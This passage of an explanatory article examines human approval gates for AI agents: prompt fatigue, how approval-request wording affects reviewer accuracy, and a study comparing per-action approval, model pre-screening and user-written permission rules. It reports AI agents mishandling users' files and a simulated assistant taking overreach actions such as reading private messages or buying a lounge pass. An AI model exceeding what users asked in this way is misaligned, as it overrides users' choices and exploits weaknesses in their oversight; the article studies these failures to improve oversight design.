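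People seem to treat larger decisions differently. Hyrax also relays that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of that gap must arise because a user may reject a plan simply to try a different approach. Still, asking the user to approve one plan and then checking that the agent's actions stay within it would take less of their attention than asking about thirty commands.

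Prompts can fail because there are too many of them or because they tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of AI agents mishandling users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Asking less often would therefore solve only part of the problem, because even an alert reviewer can't judge a script from its name. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts prevented damage.

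A team can measure its own reviewers' fatigue by planting faulty proposals at different points in a session. It would need about 80 faults early in sessions and about 80 late to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. A large team could plant that many, but a single developer would have to rely on catch rates measured in other people.

### What an ask should show

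The wording of a request can change how accurately people answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to decide whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person saw 80 images that an AI system was too uncertain to classify itself. The researchers chose the images so that the AI's best guess was right on half of them. With each image, people saw no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's guess, or both the note and the guess.

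People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they saw only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message to mean the image was difficult, so they concentrated harder. Seeing the AI's guess made people less accurate on average. Showing only the guess raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, so seeing a correct guess could improve their accuracy less than seeing a wrong one could reduce it.

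A veto gate can't hide the AI's guess, because the reviewer has to see the proposed action, so the relevant comparison is between seeing the guess alone and seeing it with the note. The published averages imply accuracies of about 56% with the guess alone and 59% with the note added. The note still seems to help, but it only brings people back to roughly their accuracy with no message. The images were unusually hard, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks. People may also stop noticing the note if every request carries the same one.

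*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians using an AI system that withheld predictions that might mislead them. This partly offset the harm that inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who learned that the AI was abstaining made significantly more false negative errors, missing more real problems, possibly because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. A reviewer who made the same mistake at a veto gate would approve a harmful action, so "the system is unsure" may be a worse message than "the system thinks this may delete customer data".

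A team should test the wording of its approval requests on its own reviewers, and measure missed dangers separately from overall accuracy. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a useful design that assigns 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, with 12 decisions each. Two versions contain the same facts, but one lists the agent's earlier actions in chronological order and the other links them to their combined consequences. Comparing these two separates the effect of organizing information from the effect of adding more.

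### Letting users set rules in advance

Another way to save attention is to let people decide once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and personal tasks. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, or actions that went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

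One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model let eight harmless actions run and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data). Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

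| | Approve every action | Model checks first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreach actions that ran | 40% | 46% | 60% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, and 14.5 points less than the model's check. Only the first difference remained reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which could have distorted the result. But the gaps were larger among the first 94 participants, who were all randomly assigned, at 25 and 19 points. Only 16 of them had rules, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

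The rules offered little protection because most of them left each decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about under those rules. Users had individually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. The clearest example is private data, where both actions were overreach. Choosing "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work, but only 10 of 35 people did. They couldn't have known that both actions would be overreach when they wrote the rule, and "ask" must have looked like the careful choice.

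It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. They saw a selected set of prompts, because anyone who wrote "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. This selection can't explain the whole gap, since the last row of the table counts every overreach action, with or without a prompt. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

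Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the decisions took only about two minutes altogether and the rules group saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything. The model's check raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70%, yet people approved slightly more of the overreach. Removing harmless prompts doesn't make people more careful if they aren't told that the remaining ones deserve more suspicion.

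Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and the study counts those approvals as failures of protection. Because the day was simulated, nobody lost money or privacy by clicking "approve". The ranking of the three designs is therefore more informative than the individual percentages.

The rules didn't reliably save time over the day either. Writing and using them took an average of 129 seconds, compared with 142 for approving every action, and the difference was within the margin of error. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so a team can't use satisfaction surveys to tell whether its gate works.

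Yan suggests showing users examples of what an "ask" rule would send back to them, and how often. The system could also look for patterns in their answers and propose narrower rules. For instance, if a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, it could offer to allow those messages while still asking about new recipients. A rule like that settles decisions in advance without covering too much. But it also turns past approvals into permanent permission, including any the user gave without reading, so the system should ask the user to confirm the rule when they aren't busy with something else.
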